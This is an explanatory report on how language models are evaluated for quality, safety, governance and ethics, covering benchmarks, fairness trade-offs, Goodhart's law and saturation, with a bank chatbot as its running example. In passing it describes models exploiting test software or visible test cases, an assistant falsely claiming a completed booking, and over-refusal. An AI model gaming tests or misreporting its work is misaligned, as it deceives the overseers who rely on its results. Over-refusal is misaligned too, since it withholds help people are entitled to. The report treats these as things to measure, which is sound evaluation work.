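# Evaluating language models across quality, safety, governance and ethics

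## Four dimensions of evaluation and the parts of a test

Evaluating a language model means giving it, or a product built on it, a set of inputs and judging the outputs. A software company may want the model that makes the fewest mistakes, while a bank may care more that its chatbot keeps customers' data private and follows the bank's lending rules. Such concerns fall into four broad dimensions: quality, safety, governance and ethics. Shared tests are common for quality, patchy for safety and scarce for governance and ethics, largely because the dimensions differ in what an evaluator needs before calling an answer correct.

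A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and generates a likely continuation. Most recent LLMs are deep neural networks trained on a very large body of text (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023, *Auditing large language models*). Some researchers define "large" by the number of adjustable parameters, others by the amount of training text. After this general training, developers adapt the model with a much smaller set of examples or with human ratings of its answers. The same model can serve as a spell-checker, a coding tool or a medical chatbot, so it is hard to assess without considering how it is used.

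### Model, application and organisation

Lawyers and engineers often use "model" and "system" loosely. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and searched regulations, standards and policy documents for definitions. They found 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term, but only 43 of an AI model. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Recital 97 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, similarly treats a model as a component that needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. According to the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, AI agents, which use tools and take several steps towards a goal, will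 usually count as systems for the same reason.

A system of this kind that serves a particular purpose is an application. One example is a chat assistant that a bank offers its customers. The bank licenses the model from an AI developer and adds components like those described in the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). An input filter screens each customer's message. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions about tone and forbidden topics. A search component fetches passages from the bank's fee schedule, and an output filter checks the reply before the customer sees it. An excellent model can still quote last year's fees if the search component returns an old document. Conversely, IMDA warns that an application can give a correct answer after retrieving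 irrelevant documents, so it recommends testing the components as well as the final output.

The distinction has had legal consequences. Sun and colleagues discuss a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of a chat application, AlienChat, of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the underlying model because components they had added elicited the behaviour. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over the personal data used to train the model behind it. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, although the data may have remained embedded in the model.

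AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* (2025) matched 17 organisations deploying generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, because much existing testing covered the safety of models but not the reliability of finished applications.

Organisations can be evaluated separately from their models. Mökander and colleagues propose governance audits of the companies that build models, model audits before release, and application audits that continue after deployment. A governance audit examines process: who is accountable, how the company manages quality, and what records it keeps. Model and application audits examine performance. At the bank, an auditor might want to know who may change the assistant's instructions and whether anyone reviewed the last change, which can't be established by sending messages to the assistant.

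Mökander and colleagues limited their governance audits to model developers because it would be difficult to audit the many scattered companies that build on the models. This leaves out the bank, which writes many of the rules its assistant has to follow. EU law does cover such companies. Under the definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025), a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name, while a deployer uses one. An organisation can be both, and a bank that commissions an assistant and runs it under its own brand may well be both.

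### The parts of a test

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases and a scoring method that evaluators use to compare systems. IMDA likens it to a school exam, which has a question paper and answer key, a grading scale and a grader. For an assistant that deals with customers, dividing the test into a few more parts is helpful.

The *input* is what the system receives, such as the message "What does a replacement card cost?" The *context* is everything else that affects what the right answer is. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes the users, their goals and tasks, and the technical, social and organisational setting. For the bank, the most important parts are who is asking and which policy is in force.

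The *response* is what the system produces, which includes more than words if the system can act. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, a record of everything that happened during an attempt, from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. For example, an assistant may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation.

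The *ground truth* is the answer or verdict that the test case treats as correct. A *judge* compares the response with it. The judge can be code, a person, or a second language model with scoring instructions, called an LLM judge. Code is cheap to run and gives the same verdict every time, but a strict rule may reject "five pounds" when the answer key has "£5". An LLM judge can recognise paraphrases, but its verdicts can change between runs and it may score longer answers higher. Human experts are slow and expensive, but evaluators still need them to check the automatic judges. A *metric* turns the verdicts into a number.

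The simplest metric is the pass rate, the number of acceptable responses divided by the number scored. Suppose the bank tries four questions about cards (the fees are invented):

| Customer's message | Ground truth | Assistant's response | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does a replacement card cost? | £5 | "A new card costs £5." | Pass |
| Can you send one abroad? | Yes, for £15 | "Yes, that costs £15." | Pass |
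| Is there a fee for paying in Spain? | 2% of the payment | "No, there is no fee." | Fail |
| How do I freeze a lost card? | In the app, under "Cards" | "Open Cards in the app and tap Freeze." | Pass |

The pass rate is 3/4, or 75%, but four responses are too few for a precise estimate. A standard 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) runs from about 30% to 95%. With 30 passes out of 40, the rate would still be 75%, but the interval would narrow to between 60% and 86%. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one.

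A language model can also give different answers to the same question, so evaluators often run several trials of each test case. Anthropic describes scoring them by whether at least one trial succeeds or by whether all of them do. If each trial succeeds with probability 0.75, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in three is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, and the chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%. A programmer who can discard bad attempts may reasonably use the first score, but a bank whose customers each get one answer has to consider the chance that every answer is right.

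This arithmetic does not show that the test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what its name describes. A model's answers to four questions about cards reveal little about how it handles questions about mortgages, so a test called "customer service" that contained only card questions would mislead readers.

The vocabulary varies. Anthropic's "task" is a "test item" in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the EU. The guide calls a set of tasks an "evaluation". It notes that others call the set a "benchmark" and reserve "evaluation" for the testing activity as a whole.

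### What makes an answer correct in each dimension

**Quality** is how accurately, completely and clearly a response answers the request. Its ground truth comes from a reference answer or an expert. The fee schedule is enough for the replacement card. If a customer asks for an explanation of fixed and variable mortgage rates, many answers could be good, so the bank would need a mortgage adviser to write marking criteria. Anthropic advises that two experts working separately should reach the same verdict on a test case, and that the case needs rewriting if they don't.

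**Safety** is how well a system avoids causing or enabling harm, including when someone is trying to make it do so. An evaluator has to define harm and assume a particular attacker. In the bank's test case, a person posing as a technician asks the assistant to print other customers' card numbers. Disclosing any such number counts as harm, and the attacker has only the chat window and twenty tries. The same assistant might pass this test and fail one that allows a thousand tries or access to the system prompt, and both results could be right because they concern different attackers.

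**Governance** is how closely the application and the organisation follow the rules that bind them, and whether someone is accountable when they do not. The ground truth is a rule or a record. Suppose the bank requires an identity check before any refund. A customer asks for a refund of a £60 charge, and the assistant replies politely and issues it. This looks like a success on quality, but the assistant fails the governance test if the log contains no identity check. In a similar example from Anthropic, automatic graders check that the agent's actions include an identity check and that the refund does not exceed a limit. A test of the organisation might check whether the bank can produce a signed approval of its current refund rule.

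**Ethics** concerns how a system ought to treat people where law and policy leave the choice open. The ground truth is a norm that reasonable people may dispute. For example, a customer who is behind on two loans asks how to raise her overdraft limit so that she can lend money to her brother. She qualifies under the bank's rules. The assistant could just give her the steps, or it could also mention her debts and suggest free debt advice, which some customers would find considerate and others intrusive. Anthropic's two-expert standard works badly here because rewriting the question until the experts agreed would remove the disagreement the evaluator wanted to study. An evaluator can instead state which norm the test applies, or record how a group of people divide over the answer.

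### The AI Index list and where the dimensions overlap

Other authors divide the field differently. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, arranges the dimensions of "responsible AI" in three layers:

- **Core function and behaviours:** validity and reliability; privacy; data stewardship; fairness and bias; transparency and auditability; explainability; autonomy and human agency; environmental sustainability; factuality and truthfulness.
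- **System integrity and risk controls:** security; safety; robustness.
- **Governance, accountability and enforcement:** accountability and liability; human oversight and contestability.

Validity and factuality belong mostly to quality, the risk controls mostly to safety, and fairness and autonomy mostly to ethics. Data stewardship and auditability are in the layer on core behaviour, but an evaluator would usually test them against rules and records, as in governance. Privacy could belong to almost any of the four dimensions. If the assistant gives a stranger a customer's address, the customer may come to harm, the bank may have broken data protection law, and many people would think the disclosure wrong even if no law forbade it.

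Authors also draw the boundaries differently. Levinson and Feldman (2026), in *From Performance to Purpose*, sort evaluation into performance, interaction, operations and governance. Their governance category includes security, privacy and a model's vulnerability to prompts that bypass its restrictions, though many researchers would class that vulnerability under safety. An earlier Singaporean survey, AI Verify Foundation's *Cataloguing LLM Evaluations* (2023), used five categories and acknowledged that some tests belonged in more than one. Overlap does little harm if the evaluator states which standard produced the verdict, but it causes problems when someone adds up scores and counts the same failure twice.

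### One request with several correct answers

Suppose the bank's assistant receives the message "What is the balance on Maria Keller's account?" The words stay the same in every row below.

| Who is asking, according to the login | Policy in force | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Another customer | Only account holders and registered representatives may see a balance | Withhold it |
| Maria Keller | The same | Give it |
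| Her son, who has a registered power of attorney | The same | Give it |
| Her son, with the same power of attorney | Representatives must now telephone | Withhold it and give the number |
| A fraud investigator at the bank | Staff may view accounts in their open cases, and this is one | Give it and log the access |

Only the policy changed between the son's first and second requests. A test case written under the old policy would now mark the right answer as wrong, so each case needs to record the policy version as well as the asker's role. The role has to come from the login, because anyone can type "I am her son". To test safety, an evaluator can put that sentence in a stranger's message and leave the login unchanged.

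This dependence on circumstances explains why IMDA's guidelines recommend ready-made benchmarks for several risks but none for data leakage. What counts as a leak depends on which data an application can reach and, as the son's case shows, on who is entitled to see it.

An assistant can also fail by being too cautious. In a pilot, NIST had testers try to extract television plot spoilers from chatbots, as a harmless stand-in for private information. NIST counted a violation when an application released prohibited content and also when it withheld permitted content, which researchers call over-refusal. An assistant that refused all five requests about Maria Keller's account would be right to withhold the balance in only two of them, so its pass rate would be at most 40%, although it would score 100% against an answer key that listed "refuse" for every request.

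## Arguments about whether a standard metric is possible

A standard metric for a dimension would let different evaluators test different systems and get comparable numbers. Some obstacles are matters of principle. For example, no lending model can meet certain pairs of fairness definitions at once unless special conditions hold. Other obstacles come from the cost of good tests or from developers' incentives, and those could shrink.

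### From a broad idea to a score

No one can observe "harm" or "fairness" directly. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) compare these concepts with ideology and democracy, which social scientists have been measuring for more than fifty years. They divide measurement into four levels. The *background concept* covers everything people might mean by a term. The *systematized concept* is an explicit definition that specifies what to look for. *Measurement instruments*, such as annotators' instructions and scoring rules, apply the definition, and the *measurements* are the resulting scores.

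Their main example is one kind of harm, text that demeans social groups. An evaluator might choose groups such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. A definition that mentions threats to people's dignity is still too vague to apply, so the evaluator uses linguistics and social psychology to find patterns that annotators can count, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. A response's score is the sum of these counts.

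Two competent teams can start from the same idea and diverge at every later step. Suppose both test the bank's assistant (the scores are invented):

| Level | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Broad idea | Text that demeans social groups | The same |
| Definition | Equating a group with an animal, object or disease | The same, plus slurs and calling disabled people "inspirational" |
| Instrument | Trained crowdworkers, paid per task | Members of the groups concerned |
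| Sample | 1,000 ordinary chats | 1,000 chats that mention one of the groups |
| Score | 2 occurrences | 31 occurrences |

Team B used a wider definition and looked where demeaning text was most likely to appear, so a manager who saw only the scores might wrongly think that the assistant had become much worse between the two tests.

Wallach and colleagues separate disputes about the concept from disputes about the instrument. If Team A's crowdworkers overlooked a comparison with vermin, that is a problem with the instrument, and better training would fix it. Whether "inspirational" demeans disabled people is a dispute about the concept. Disabled customers can join that dispute without knowing any machine learning if someone has written the definition down, but often no one has. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, define a stereotype so loosely that crowdworkers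 had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one.

Tests of quality and privacy have similar gaps. Scores on some mathematics benchmarks correlate with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data, although that frequency should not affect reasoning. A test of whether a model repeats its training data needs a minimum length for a match, and a threshold of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) will find more leaks than one of 50.

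In measurement theory, construct validity rests on several kinds of evidence. Wallach and colleagues would ask whether Team A's score looks reasonable to a colleague and covers the main things people mean by "demeaning". The score should roughly agree with an established measure of the same thing, and it should not rise merely because the assistant is curt about a late payment. It should also fit what is already known, for instance that demeaning text leads to complaints, and help predict related events outside the test. Evaluators should also consider the consequences of using the score. For example, a filter built on it might block a disabled customer who wants help writing about her own life. No fixed amount of this evidence makes a score valid, and evaluators have to gather it again when they use the test in a new setting.

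A safety test can measure something quite different from what its score is taken to show. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) gives the example of a model that can find errors planted in published laboratory protocols. This isn't direct evidence that the model could help someone rescue a failed experiment, which is closer to what a biosecurity official wants to know. Batalis doesn't regard this as a fault in the test, which may be well designed for the narrower question.

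None of this rules out a standard metric. But evaluators may currently share only a name for what they measure, and they would also have to agree on a definition, an instrument and a sample.

### Whether ethics has a ground truth

*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2022) argues that researchers could not build a benchmark for ethics even if they agreed on procedure. It begins with moral dilemmas, which some AI researchers use as test cases. In the best-known dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In a variant, the only way to save the five is to push someone off a footbridge into the trolley's path. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, would act in both cases. A follower of Kant would at least refuse to push, because pushing uses a person as a mere means.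 Philosophers use such cases to expose these disagreements, so researchers who mark one option correct misunderstand what the cases are for.

Polling people does not establish what is morally right. The Moral Machine, an online game from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked players whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Its data describe the players' stated preferences, and LaCroix and Luccioni consider it a fallacy to infer from those preferences what the car ought to do.

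LaCroix and Luccioni also argue that a benchmark needs a ground truth, and that philosophers dispute whether ethics has one. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. Emotivists hold that such claims express feelings and are neither true nor false, and error theorists think they are all false. Anyone who builds an ethics benchmark has taken the realists' side, usually without defending it. LaCroix and Luccioni add that even if the realists are right, deployed systems will encounter rare situations that no dataset covers.

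That last argument would also rule out a benchmark of medical questions, which can't cover every patient either. Rare mistakes in medicine can also be disastrous, yet evaluators still learn something from such a benchmark. The argument about realism is better, but it applies to a score meant to measure how ethical a system is, not to a score for following a stated norm. Suppose the bank decides that its assistant should mention free debt advice to every customer who is behind on a loan, and the assistant does so in 62 cases out of 100. An emotivist and a realist can both accept that number. LaCroix and Luccioni themselves recommend talking about "values" instead of "ethics", because the word "values" makes people ask whose values they are. However, two banks could compare their scores only if they had adopted the same norm.

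### Testing moral competence without an answer key

Another reply is to test how a system arrives at its moral judgements. Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, with colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities, set out a roadmap for this in *Nature* in 2026. They distinguish moral performance (producing appropriate answers) from moral competence (producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations). A model trained on every well-known dilemma and the commentary on it may perform well by imitation, which they call the facsimile problem.

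Their remedy is to write unfamiliar cases and vary the details. According to UAB Reporter (2026), published by the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the co-authors teaches, a competent model should judge a lie to a spouse differently if it protects a surprise party, but not if it is told on a Tuesday instead of a Monday. An evaluator needs only modest moral agreement to write such a test. These tests cannot resolve every disagreement, because norms differ between cultures, and the roadmap suggests that different cultures may need separate evaluations.

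Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, go further and do almost entirely without an answer key. In one of their three scenarios, a support agent may recommend a dearer plan to a confused elderly customer who has already declined an upgrade because of the cost. The researchers wrote the scenario in five wordings and raised the extra price in five steps, from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. They ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times and recorded how often the agent recommended the plan. Neither choice counted as wrong. They looked instead for four properties:

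- **Verdict stability:** rewording the scenario should not change the rate.
- **Monotonicity:** as the price rises, the rate may stay put or move in one direction, but it should not go up and down.
- **Decisiveness:** the rate should be well away from 50%, where the agent might as well be tossing a coin.
- **Pareto viability:** when everyone affected prefers one option and every relevant authority permits it, the agent should choose it. Extra runs added facts that settled the matter, such as a rule against upselling to vulnerable customers.

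To measure stability, Libert and colleagues calculate how much the rate varies between wordings and subtract the variation that chance alone would produce. If the five wordings gave rates of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the variance would be 0.1. With 100 runs per wording and an average rate of 50%, chance would account for about 0.5 × 0.5 / 100 = 0.0025 of that, so nearly all the variation would come from the wording.

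None of the nine frontier models in the study behaved coherently across all three scenarios. Rewording alone shifted the rate by up to 99 percentage points, so a bank that tested only one phrasing could get almost any result. Success in one scenario also did not predict success in another.

The method still makes some moral assumptions. Libert and colleagues acknowledge that Pareto viability is one, and someone also has to decide which details are morally irrelevant before treating a rewording as empty. An agent that fails the four conditions has no consistent policy to assess, but an agent can pass them and still behave badly. For example, one that sold the more expensive plan to every confused customer unless a rule forbade it would satisfy all four. Libert and colleagues therefore describe the conditions as a floor for alignment rather than a target.

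Other results are more encouraging. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports that irrelevant changes to a case altered how many moral considerations eight models listed, but had little effect on what those considerations were. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to affect models' answers. Both findings can be right, since a model may list the same considerations every time and still choose differently.

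A third group of researchers still uses an answer key, but to score a model's reasoning rather than its verdict. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) scores five skills, including picking out the morally relevant features of a case and noticing when information is missing. This is more informative than scoring the verdict, but it brings back a human standard, because someone has to decide which features are relevant.

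### Definitions of fairness that conflict

Fairness raises a different problem, which would remain even if everyone valued fairness and had perfect data. Suppose the bank uses a language model to read account notes and flag customers who are likely to miss a payment, and then lowers their overdraft limits. The bank tests the model on two groups of 1,000 customers each. The base rate, which is the share of customers who go on to miss a payment, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B.

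In each group, the model flags 80% of the customers who will miss a payment (the true-positive rate) and wrongly flags 20% of those who will pay (the false-positive rate).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will miss a payment | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Will pay | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, flagged | 100 | 160 |
| All flagged | 500 | 320 |
| Precision (share of flags that are right) | 400/500 = 0.80 | 160/320 = 0.50 |

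A flag is right four times out of five in group A but only half the time in group B. Better engineering of the same kind would not remove the difference, as a little algebra shows. Write *p* for the base rate, *T* for the true-positive rate and *F* for the false-positive rate. Correct flags make up a share *pT* of the whole group, and wrong flags a share (1 − *p*)*F*. Dividing one by the other gives

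precision / (1 − precision) = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [*T* / *F*].

If *T* and *F* are the same in both groups and neither is zero, the last factor is also the same, so precision can be equal only if *p* is equal. When base rates differ, a model with equal error rates therefore cannot have equal precision, unless it never flags customers who would have paid or never flags customers who would not have.

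The bank could equalise precision instead, but only by making the error rates unequal. To reach a precision of 0.80 in group B while still catching 80% of the missed payments, it would have to cut that group's false-positive rate to 5%. A reliable customer in group A would then be four times as likely to lose part of her overdraft as a reliable customer in group B.

This conflict lay behind a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. The tool's developer, Northpointe, replied that high-risk ratings were equally accurate for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that any tool whose high-risk ratings are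 equally accurate for two groups must have unequal error rates if the groups reoffend at different rates. In the data from Broward County, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for tools that give each person a probability. They considered three fairness conditions. A score of 30% should mean a 30% chance of the outcome in each group. People who have the outcome should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do not. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or both groups have the same base rate, whether the scores come from an algorithm or a person.

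How much this matters depends on how strictly one reads "equal". *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and Drushchak, 2023) showed that many models can satisfy several definitions of fairness at once if the conditions are loosened slightly. With base rates of 51% and 39% and the bank model's error rates, precision would be 0.81 and 0.72, a gap that a regulator might tolerate. With base rates of 50% and 20%, the gap would be 30 percentage points. But Kleinberg and colleagues proved that satisfying all three conditions even approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

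A standard could therefore require the bank to publish its error rates and precision for each group, but it could not, in general, require both measures to be equal across groups. Someone has to decide whether it matters more that reliable customers in each group run the same risk of being wrongly flagged, or that a flag is equally likely to be correct in each group.

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that a general-purpose model serves many populations and purposes, each with its own requirements for fairness, so there is no single set of customers on whom to calculate the rates. Developers also cannot make the model fair by hiding people's characteristics, because text reveals them constantly and removing them damages the meaning. In a story where Alice finds South America easy to travel in because she grew up in Portugal, deleting "Portugal"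 removes the explanation. Anthis and colleagues recommend evaluating fairness in particular contexts. The bank's flagging tool is one such context, with a known population and a definite outcome.

The same arithmetic applies to safety tests. Suppose a filter catches 80% of attacks and wrongly blocks 20% of ordinary messages. On a benchmark where half the messages are attacks, its precision is 0.80. If attacks make up 1% of real traffic, its precision falls to about 0.04, meaning that about 96% of the messages it blocks are ordinary.

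### Goodhart's law and fixed public tests

Goodhart's law, which comes from economic policy, holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) apply the law to language models, using an existing division of it into four forms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional form of Goodhart's law can occur without dishonesty. Suppose a developer has twenty versions of a model, each of which would answer 70% of all possible questions correctly. The developer runs them on a public test of 100 questions and releases the one with the highest score. If the versions' errors are independent, the winner will score about 78% on average, with the extra eight points due to luck. It would score about 70% on a new set of questions.

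In the causal form, something raises the score without raising the ability behind it. Suppose a fifth of the test questions and their answers were in the training data, and the model memorised them. If its accuracy on the other questions is 70%, it would score 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 100% = 76%. In the extremal form, developers push a useful sign of quality too far. Longer answers, for example, may be more complete, but only up to a point. In the adversarial form, a person or the system under test exploits the metric on purpose. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a report by the evaluator METR on models that exploited the testing software or visible test cases instead of completing the task. They also warn that a suspicious score is not enough to identify which form is at work.

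A fixed public test is especially likely to become unreliable because its questions stay the same while developers keep training and selecting models. Replacing the questions helps. LiveBench, for instance, draws on recent material that models are less likely to have seen. But new questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, which makes it difficult to compare this year's models with last year's. If the questions are secret, outsiders also can't check them for mistakes.

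For safety, publishing a list of attacks lets developers block those exact attacks while leaving close variants open. In governance, the target is often a document, such as a signed approval for each change to a bank's refund rule, and a director can sign the approval without reading the change.

### The case for a shared convention

Wallach and colleagues report hearing the objection that current evaluations may be flawed but more or less work and are used by everyone. The objection has merit, because a bank choosing between two assistants mainly needs to know which is better. If a test understates both by ten points, the bank will still choose correctly. A shared test also lets researchers repeat one another's results and lets people compare models before philosophers agree about fairness.

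The argument holds only if the test's errors affect both systems in the same way. Suppose two assistants each give good answers to 80% of questions, but one writes longer replies. An LLM judge that favours length might score that one at 85% and the other at 75%. Every bank that used the same judge would make the same mistake, and their agreement would look like confirmation that the scores were right.

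Wallach and colleagues answer that rough evaluations are no longer good enough now that AI systems are widely used. They want to standardise the measurement process so that anyone can see when two scores are comparable. A shared test is compatible with this if its designers state what they chose and why.

A convention works best when several choices would do equally well. For example, it matters more that everyone uses the same threshold for a leak than whether that threshold is 30 repeated tokens or 50. A convention works less well when the choice determines who bears the errors. If banks agreed to equalise precision, their scores would become comparable, but the reliable customers who lost their overdrafts more often would still have grounds for complaint.

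### Obstacles of principle, cost and incentive

The objections bear unequally on the four dimensions:

| Dimension | Principle | Cost | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Weak where an answer can be checked, stronger for matters of taste or judgement | Expert answers and fresh questions | Developers select and train models for public tests |
| Safety | Moderate: evaluators must choose a definition of harm and an attacker | Skilled attackers and many attempts | Developers can block published attacks and withhold poor results |
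| Governance | Weak within one organisation, because its rules supply the ground truth | New test cases for each set of rules, and access to records | Organisations can produce documents without changing what they do |
| Ethics | Strong: disputed norms and conflicting definitions of fairness | Many variations of each case, across cultures | Buyers may prefer a product that favours them over others |

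LaCroix and Luccioni illustrate the last entry with a self-driving car. Even if sacrificing the passenger to save five pedestrians were right, customers might prefer a car that always protected its passenger, which would give manufacturers a reason to call that car ethical.

Even narrow tests take substantial resources. Libert and colleagues ran 10,500 trials per model, or 94,500 across nine models, to cover three scenarios. In a survey reported by Stanford HAI, organisations most often named gaps in knowledge (59%) and tight budgets (48%) as obstacles to responsible AI. More money and training would help with these obstacles but would not reconcile two definitions of fairness.

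Governance has few shared tests, mostly for practical reasons. Two banks with opposite rules about who can see a balance can't share an answer key, but they could share a procedure for turning a rule into test cases that record the asker's role and the policy version. Conventions already exist for how organisations manage AI. In the same survey, 36% of respondents named the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 as an influence on their practices, and 33% named NIST's risk management framework.

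## Surveys of existing benchmarks and of developers' reports

Researchers have surveyed published tests and found many, including tests for safety and bias, but the designers of these tests often skip basic steps. Other researchers have surveyed the results that AI developers report and found few from tests of safety or ethics.

### How designers define and score their benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". They then used a small language model, GPT-4o mini, to remove irrelevant articles. A team of 29 experts checked the remaining 522 by hand and excluded another 77.

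About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 48% of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be, so only about 41% of all the papers gave a widely accepted definition. In 12% of cases, the designers used only data that was easy to obtain, which can distort a test. For example, a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses convenient numbers, so a model's score on it may not predict how the model handles larger numbers. About 53% of the papers offered some evidence of construct validity.

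Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose one assistant answers 82 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 78. If the two sets of answers are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +15 percentage points. The second assistant could easily be better, even though a bank that saw only the two scores would probably buy the first.

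Two reviewers each coded a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was only moderate, averaging 0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is expected by chance. A judgement such as whether a definition is contested may well depend on the reader. The 16% figure is probably more reliable, since it is easier to tell whether a paper contains error bars.

### Benchmarks that no longer separate the leading models

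A benchmark is saturated when the leading systems' scores are too similar to distinguish between them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They drew candidates from widely cited papers and from 61 documents that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. They then searched for more benchmarks of the kinds that were scarce in the sample, such as multilingual ones, and excluded any without reasonably current scores for several models.

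Their index compares the best score, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅. It divides the gap by the error one would expect from a limited number of questions:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √[*s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*m* + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)/*m*]

saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

Here *m* is an "effective" number of questions, which Akhtar and colleagues set to the square root of the actual number so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate the results. An index near 1 means that the top five models are practically indistinguishable. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, which counts as high saturation, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

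The index depends heavily on the choice of *m*. For a benchmark of 400 questions on which the best model scores 92% and the fifth best 90%, the index is 0.95 (very high) with *m* = 20 but 0.38 (moderate) with *m* = 400. When Akhtar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the real number of questions, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% remained in the same one of five bands. Their ranking is therefore more reliable than their headline finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated. The index would also be high if the top five models all scored about 30%. They call this stagnation, because better models might still get different scores on such a test.

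Keeping the questions secret did not seem to prevent saturation, but the sample had only four private benchmarks, compared with 56 public ones, which is too few to settle the matter. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. That difference was not statistically significant, but when Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the factors together, age was one of the two most consistent predictors. The other was size. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because more questions mean a smaller expected error in the formula. Benchmarks written by experts were also less saturated than others of a similar age.

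Saturation can be good news, because if every assistant on the market answers the bank's questions about fees correctly, the bank can stop testing for that and choose on other grounds. But models' scores can also cluster below 100% because the answer key is wrong. Stanford HAI reports that 2% to 42% of the questions on each of nine widely used benchmarks were invalid, with the highest figure for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. However, the axis of its chart is labelled "Precision@50", which usually refers to the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turn out to be faulty. If so, the rate across all of GSM8K could be much lower.

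### Many safety datasets but no common protocol

The best-known count of safety tests is now mainly of historical interest. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) found 102 open datasets for evaluating or improving the safety of language models, published between June 2018 and February 2024. They put a draft list online, asked other researchers for additions and followed the references in each paper. Their definition of safety was broad enough to include 26 datasets on social bias and 17 on moral and social values, which this report would class as ethics.

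They then read the release documents of 31 leading models. Developers reported safety results for 24 of the models, but across all 31 they used only 12 of the 102 datasets, and seven of those only once. The most common was TruthfulQA, used in 16 releases. It tests whether a model repeats common human misconceptions, which is arguably a matter of quality rather than safety. For 13 of the 24 models, developers used undisclosed test data, so no one else could run the same tests on competing models.

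Ulurmak and Kurban reviewed more recent work, searching for English-language studies from January 2018 to June 2026. They found 2,734 records and included 373 studies after removing duplicates and irrelevant papers. They found no protocol covering several dimensions that evaluators had applied consistently to a panel of ten frontier models. HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and StrongREJECT, which tests whether models refuse forbidden ones, each standardise part of a safety test, but evaluators still choose different attackers, judges and numbers of attempts.

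Those choices can overwhelm any difference between models. An attack that works on 2% of independent attempts has an 87% chance of working at least once in 100. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore want every safety result to come with six details:

- what counts as harmful
- what access the attacker has
- how many attempts the attacker gets
- who or what judges the responses
- how often the system refuses harmless requests
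- the exact model version and settings

Their review also repeats the 16% figure from Bean and colleagues and the count of 29 saturated benchmarks from Akhtar and colleagues. These numbers appear in all three works, but they are not independent findings.

### What developers report

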